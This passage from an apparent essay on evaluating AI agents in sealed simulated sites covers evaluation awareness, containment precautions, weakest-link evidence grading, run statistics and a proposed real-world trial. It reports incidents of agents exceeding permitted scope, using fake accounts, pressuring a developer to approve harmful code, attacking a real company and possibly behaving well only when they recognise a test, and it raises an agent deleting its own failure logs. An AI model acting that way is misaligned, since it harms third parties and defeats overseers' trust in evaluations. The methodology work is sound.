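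Good behaviour is much harder to interpret when the agent recognises that it is being tested. In July 2026, AISI had its own incident after deliberately giving agents internet access. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that agents went beyond their permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 pressed a real developer to approve harmful code. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* reports that AISI was unsure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test.

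AISI and Anthropic published further analyses on 23 October, and both found that newer models behaved badly far less often. Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed, but AISI could not rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised an evaluation. Either explanation would produce the same drop in bad behaviour. According to Heidari and colleagues, another outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment at all because its output so often included statements that it was being tested.

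The opposing view is therefore persuasive about capability and bad behaviour, but weak when someone uses a clean record in a simulated office as evidence that an agent is safe to employ in a real one.

### Keeping the compound sealed

An agent may misjudge whether its world is real, so the designer has to make sure that such a mistake harms nobody. A simulated compound should have no connection to a live network, and no real person, company or address should be a target. The telephone in the lobby should reach only the simulated laboratory, and an email to the police should go to a simulated police station. A real person can still play the receptionist if they have agreed to it and the agent can reach them only through the simulation.

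This is easier for a compound than for a security exercise, because the courier needs no web browser and no control over the host computer. He only has to send text commands, which the program can check against a list. A compound that receives live data from a real building should not be able to send data back.

The incidents also suggest some less obvious precautions.

| Precaution | What happened without it |
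|---|---|
| Check the isolation before the first run instead of relying on somebody's assurance | Anthropic and its partner both thought the test machines were offline |
| Make sure that no real company uses the invented names | Opus 4.7 attacked the real namesake of its fictional target |
| Monitor the runs as they happen, with the power to stop them | Anthropic found the incidents in July, although the earliest of the first three dated from April |
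| Confirm that the task is possible, and let the agent give up | Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its target and tried eight times to leave the task, but couldn't |

Monitoring may be the most important safeguard. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the 2026 incidents at different organisations had different causes, but nobody was watching in any of them. According to ITPro, Anthropic now requires outside testers to monitor continuously, work without internet access, and check whether tasks are possible.

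The designer could let the courier give up with a single command that ends the run and reports that he can't make the delivery. The designer should score giving up separately from failure. An agent that stops because the laboratory has closed, or because it is no longer sure whose building it is in, has done what a sensible employer would want.

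## What a simulated result can support

If a company runs a sealed simulation of its site 60 times and the agent playing the courier never gets into the server room, the runs establish only that the agent failed in the simulation. The company might also conclude that its guards are good enough or that the agent is safe to let into the real building, but those conclusions depend on how closely the simulation matches the real site.

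The three views of simulated compounds also differ on how widely such a result applies. Assessing each claim separately helps, because the same runs can be good evidence for one claim and useless for another.

### Five claims, from modest to ambitious

The most modest claim is that the agent can form a certain plan. For example, an agent playing a courier might ring reception from the lobby telephone, pretend to be the laboratory and announce his own arrival. A single run can show this, even if the simulated distances and guards are unrealistic, but the agent has to come up with the idea itself rather than take it from its instructions or a menu of actions. The plan also has to rely on things that exist at real sites. If it works only because nobody in the simulated building can see who is calling, it is weak evidence about a real one. An agent that never thinks of the plan in 60 runs may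 still do so in the next one.

Showing that one model is a better intruder than another takes many runs, but the ranking can still be right if the simulation's errors affect both models equally, such as by making every guard too slow. The ranking goes wrong when an error favours one model's strengths. For example, a site with a gullible receptionist and very good locks would favour a model that is good at persuading people over one that is good at finding routes, and a real site might reverse the order. Robotics researchers can test for this problem with SIMPLER, a method described by Singh and colleagues, which compares robot-control programs on matching real and simulated tasks and checks whether the rankings agree.

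Chance can also produce a false ranking. If one model succeeds in 24 of 60 independent runs and another in 18, the lead is 10 percentage points, but the 95% interval for the difference is about −7 to 27 points.

The company may instead want to know whether a change in guarding would help, such as locking the corridor door at half past four. The simulation then has to be right about everything the lock would change, including people's habits. Staff who have to unlock a door twenty times an afternoon may wedge it open, and a simulation that leaves this out will make the lock look too effective. The intruder also has to be free to adapt, for instance by following an employee through. It takes less evidence to show that the lock helps than to show how much. (A large effect like this may be easier to establish than a ranking of two similar models, so the order of the claims is only rough.)

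A designer can claim that an agent tends towards force only if the agent had other ways to succeed. If the guards never let anybody through, every successful agent will look aggressive. The result also depends on what the agent loses by waiting. Suppose an agent pushes past the guard in 30% of runs when waiting would make it miss its deadline, but in only 1% when it has plenty of time. This shows that the agent is willing to use force under pressure, which is a narrower finding than a general tendency. The result should also hold in several kinds of situation and with differently worded instructions, and the agent must not be behaving differently because it suspects a test.

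The most ambitious claim is a figure for the real site, such as that intruders would succeed in 12% of attempts. Without checks at the real site, this figure is a guess. Errors that would cancel out in a comparison remain in it, so the doors, the staff, the guards and the intruder's abilities all have to match reality, or the designer has to know how wrong they are and correct for it. The claim also has to specify the intruders, because the same guards will stop a larger share of bored teenagers than of professional burglars.

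### A claim is as strong as its weakest support

Singh and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into a procedure. The first step is to separate what happened in the test from what somebody wants to conclude about the world. In the company's case, the agent failed in 60 runs with particular simulated guards, instructions and scoring rules, and the company wants to conclude that the agent can't get into the real server room. A reviewer then lists the assumptions that connect the two, which the framework divides into six kinds.

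| Assumption | What a reviewer might ask about the simulated site |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | Do the doors, guards and staff behave like the real ones where it matters? |
| Coverage | Did the runs include the night shift, or an intruder with a stolen badge? |
| Observability | Would the records show an intrusion that no guard noticed? |
| Containment | What limited the harm the agent could do during the runs? |
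| Transfer | Why should the results carry over to the real building? |
| Governance | Who can examine the records, and how will they affect the decision? |

Over-claiming means skipping these questions and treating a result from a limited test as a guarantee about the real world.

Next, the reviewer grades the evidence. Singh and colleagues define 15 dimensions, including timing, the quality of the records, whether others can repeat the runs, and whether anybody has compared the results with reality. Each dimension receives a grade of strong, moderate, weak or absent for the particular claim, and unclear evidence counts as absent. The reviewer picks out the dimensions whose failure would sink the claim. The claim can be no stronger than the lowest grade among them:

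*L*(*D*) = min *e*(*d*).

Here *D* is the claim, *e*(*d*) is the grade for dimension *d*, and the minimum covers only the dimensions the claim needs.

Suppose the company's records are complete and anyone can repeat the runs, so the records and repeatability are both graded strong. The timing is moderate because somebody measured the corridors but not the guards' reactions. The receptionist is weak because nobody has compared her with a real one, and evidence of transfer is absent. The claim about the real server room is therefore graded absent. Another thousand runs wouldn't change this. A comparison with the real site could raise the claim's grade to weak, but the receptionist's grade would then also limit it. The claim that the agent failed in the 60 recorded runs can be strong because it doesn't depend on a realistic receptionist or evidence of transfer.

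The rule applies just as strictly to testbeds with physical equipment. Singh and colleagues give the example of a program that detects attacks on SWaT, a water-treatment testbed with real controllers. Such a test can have strong records and containment, but it only weakly supports the claim that the program would protect a different water plant, which may have a different layout and face attackers with different access. They also graded whole families of test set-ups against the deployment claims people might want to make, and no family was strong on evidence of transfer.

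These grades are judgements based on published work, since Singh and colleagues ran no new experiments. The rule doesn't give a probability that a site is safe, and strong grades on every dimension wouldn't prove the claim. A reviewer can raise the result by leaving out an inconvenient dimension. Singh and colleagues forbid this, but the formula can't detect it.

The framework does not quite fit a guarded site, because it groups the behaviour of surrounding people with lighting, weather and camera images, while networks and the behaviour of machinery each have their own dimension. The realism of the staff deserves a separate grade on a site where talking to the receptionist is the easiest way in.

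### When the records are wrong

A company can answer all six questions honestly and still be misled by corrupted evidence. Singh and colleagues call evidence corrupted when a change to the simulated world, the choice of scenarios, the measurements or the records makes a claim look better supported than it is. A supplier might deliver a tampered model of the building, or an agent with access to its own log might delete a failure.

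A company can make a result misleading without forging any records. Suppose the agent breaks in during six of 60 runs, and the company discards five of those six as technical faults. The reported success rate falls from 10% to 1.8%, or one run in 55.

The weakest-link rule gives some protection, because exaggerating the accuracy of the timing doesn't raise the overall result while evidence of transfer is absent. To raise it, somebody has to inflate every dimension that shares the lowest grade, or persuade the reviewer that those dimensions don't matter. Singh and colleagues also recommend registering the protocol in advance, making different people responsible for different stages, and protecting the records with hashes, short codes that no longer match if anybody edits a file. Hashes can't reveal unrecorded runs, so the company should number its runs beforehand and account for every one.

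### Sixty runs without an intrusion

Honest records of 60 failures don't mean that the agent's chance of success is zero. If it succeeds with probability *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no intrusion is (1 − *p*)<sup>60</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/60</sup> ≈ 0.049.

If the true rate in the simulation were higher than 4.9%, at least one intrusion would have occurred more than 95% of the time.

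But suppose the runs come from three simulated sites, with 20 at each, and all runs at the same site have the same outcome. This could happen if the agent always finds an unlocked window when there is one and always fails when there isn't. The company then has only three independent results, and the bound becomes 1 − 0.05<sup>1/3</sup>, or about 63%. The agent failed at these three sites, but it might still get into up to 63% of similar sites.

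In most simulations, the runs are probably somewhere between independent and near-copies of each other. The company can't tell where from sixty failures, because they would look the same in either case. It can avoid much of the problem by using more sites with fewer runs at each.

| Sites | Runs at each site | Bound if all runs are independent | Bound if runs at a site always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
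| 3 | 20 | 4.9% | 63% |
| 10 | 6 | 4.9% | 26% |
| 20 | 3 | 4.9% | 14% |
| 60 | 1 | 4.9% | 4.9% |

Even a result from 60 sites will be misleading if one designer made them all from the same floor plan, because the calculation assumes they are a random sample of the sites the company cares about. The same caution applies to published results such as VirtualCrime's, which come from 120 runs per model on only 11 maps.

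The 4.9% and the 63% both describe the agent's chances in the simulation, so neither covers the sim-to-real gap. If real receptionists are much more trusting than simulated ones, the real rate could be higher than either. The US Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual on simulations that stand in for live tests of military systems, separates statistical from systematic uncertainty for this reason. Extra runs reduce statistical uncertainty but not systematic uncertainty, which comes from an unknown but constant error.

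### Reporting a spread instead of one score

The company can at least find out which of its assumptions affect the result. The European Union requires something similar from carmakers under its 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles. A manufacturer that relies on simulation must vary the model's parameters slightly, identify those with the greatest effect, and pay particular attention to their uncertainty. Where possible, it should also compare different ways of modelling the same thing.

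For the courier's site, the company might try three guard response times, three floor plans, two judge models and two versions of the agent's instructions. That makes 36 combinations, and running each one 20 times takes 720 runs. Changing one thing at a time would take fewer runs but could miss combinations that matter, such as a slow guard who is disastrous only in a large building. The table shows some invented results.

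| What the company varied | Settings | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Guard response | 60, 100 or 150 seconds | 8%, 19%, 39% |
| Floor plan | A, B or C | 17%, 21%, 28% |
| Judge model | First or second | 26%, 18% |
| Agent's instructions | Short or detailed | 20%, 24% |

The overall average is 22%, but publishing only that number would hide most of what the company learned. A better report would include the range of success rates, from 8% to 39% depending on how quickly the guards respond, and the eight-point difference made by the choice of judge. Timing the real guards should come next, since it would remove more uncertainty than improving the judge. The difference between the two sets of instructions could easily be due to chance.

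Reporting the highest and lowest of the 36 combinations would be misleading in a different way, because each combination has only 20 runs. Even if the settings made no difference and the true rate were always 20%, the lowest combination would usually show 0% or 5%, and the highest between 35% and 45%. The averages in the table are more reliable because each combines at least 240 runs.

The same runs can test more modest claims. If one agent beats another with both judges, on all three floor plans and at every response time, its lead probably doesn't depend on the designer's choices. If changing the judge reverses their order, the company shouldn't publish a ranking.

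This kind of spread covers only the settings the company thought to try, so it isn't a confidence interval for the real site. The real site's value may fall outside the spread if, for instance, both judge models overestimate how suspicious people are.

### What weapons testers do about it

The Department of Defense compares simulations with live tests and approves a simulation for one intended use at a time. Under this approach, a simulated company site approved for comparing agents would need a new review before anyone used it to decide how many guards to hire.

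The people responsible for approval set the acceptance criteria at the start, including how much uncertainty they will tolerate. The validation plan lists what they will measure and which conditions they will vary. It also has to describe any other conditions that could significantly affect the results. For the courier's site, these might include the night shift and the weeks with a temporary receptionist.

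The developers then predict the result of a live test, run the test, compare the result with their prediction and improve the simulation. They can't validate a model with data they used to build it. A company that adjusted its simulated receptionist to fit data from January's visitors would need data from another month to check it. The live and simulated conditions have to correspond, and the developers calculate beforehand how many trials they need.

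Where live data are scarce, testers may validate the parts of a simulation and the connections between them separately. However, *M&S for T&E Guidance 3.0*, from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, puts more weight on whether the parts together represent the real system than on validating every part. Drone-Bench illustrates why, since an AI model can do well on separate parts of a job and still fail at the whole.

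Regulators of automated driving also require physical tests. Under the EU's 2022 rules, a manufacturer may use simulations as part of the approval tests but can't rely on them alone, and the authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of tests on a track and on the road. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in 2026. A UN forum has adopted a global framework that calls for credible simulation, track tests and real-world tests, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*.

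Two of these practices would be hard to copy for a site populated by language models. The EU requires manufacturers to store every version of a simulation that produced data for certification and to be able to repeat a random run exactly. A company that rents its guard's model from an AI developer may be unable to do either once the developer updates or withdraws the model.

The Department of Defense also lets testers use physical laws to extend live results to untested conditions. A braking test at one speed is a good guide to braking at a slightly higher one. No comparable law predicts how a receptionist who turned away one courier will treat a more charming one, so a simulation of people needs live checks across a wider range of situations.

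### A trial with real guards

A paired trial on one site could settle much of the disagreement. The agent would attempt the same harmless task in the simulation and in the real building, where the guards and receptionists had agreed to take part. For example, it might enter without an appointment and leave a marked envelope on a desk in the laboratory. The rules would forbid force, threats and damage to locks, and anyone could stop the exercise with an agreed phrase.

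The agent needs someone in the building to act for it. A volunteer with an earpiece could walk where the agent directs, repeat its words exactly and report what he sees and hears. He shouldn't know which model he is working for, and he mustn't improvise, because his own charm could make a bad plan work. Singh and colleagues similarly ask testers to separate what a system achieves alone from what it achieves with human help. The simulation's clock has to keep running while the model thinks, because time would also pass in the real building.

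The guards would know that exercises will take place over the next 12 weeks but not when, and the instructions for the simulated guards should include the same information. Real attempts should be mixed in with ordinary deliveries. The company would need many volunteers, since a guard who has caught one will recognise that person next time.

Before the first real attempt, the company would register its predictions, its scoring rules and its grounds for excluding an attempt. An outside party should hold the document. For a test with two agents and a corridor door that is sometimes locked and sometimes open, the predictions might look like this.

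| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Both agents will mostly try to talk their way past reception | They mostly do something that never happened in the simulation |
| Agent A will succeed more often than agent B | B is clearly ahead |
| Locking the door will cut success from 60% to 30% | Success stays about the same or rises |
| The agents will ignore a guard's request to wait in fewer than 10% of attempts | They do so in 30% |
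| Overall success will be between 35% and 55% | The real rate is clearly outside this range |

About 84 real attempts would be enough for a useful answer, with 21 for each combination of agent and door. The door would be locked in 42 attempts and open in the other 42, which gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 30%. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% would take almost 400 attempts in each condition, which few companies would tolerate.

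If the ranking and the effect of the lock carry over but the overall rate doesn't, the people who cast models as intruders can reasonably keep using the simulation for comparisons, but they would have to stop quoting its success rates as predictions. If the agents often fail for reasons that never came up in the simulation, the case for physical trials becomes much stronger. A second round could test whether simulated towns are useful by having some volunteers make ordinary deliveries for three weeks first. If the guards then treated these volunteers no differently from strangers, simulating weeks of office life would waste computation for this purpose.

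The company may use the first results to improve the simulation, but it then needs new predictions and new attempts to test the improved version. Other researchers would probably welcome the data. The Cooperative AI Foundation is seeking proposals for testbeds that can show under which real conditions people should trust a simulated result, so it evidently considers the problem unsolved.

### What the trial would still leave out

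Eighty-four attempts provide almost no information about rare events. If an agent does something dangerous once in every 1,000 deliveries, there is only an 8% chance that it will do so during the trial. If nothing dangerous happens, the 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous actions is still about 3.5%, even if the attempts are independent. They probably aren't, because the same few guards will be on duty for many of them. The results would also apply to only one site, as with the drone flights in Project Pilot.

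The trial also can't show whether an agent tends to use force, because the rules forbid force. Ignoring a guard's request to wait is a mild substitute for force, but an agent that does this may still never push a guard.

The stakes would also be low. The guards know that no intruder in the exercise will hurt them, so they may take risks they would otherwise avoid, or they may be unusually alert because they expect a test. A real burglar stands to gain money and risks prison, so he may plan for months and give up at the first sign of trouble, whereas a volunteer loses nothing when a guard stops him. Staff who agree to take part may also differ from those who refuse.
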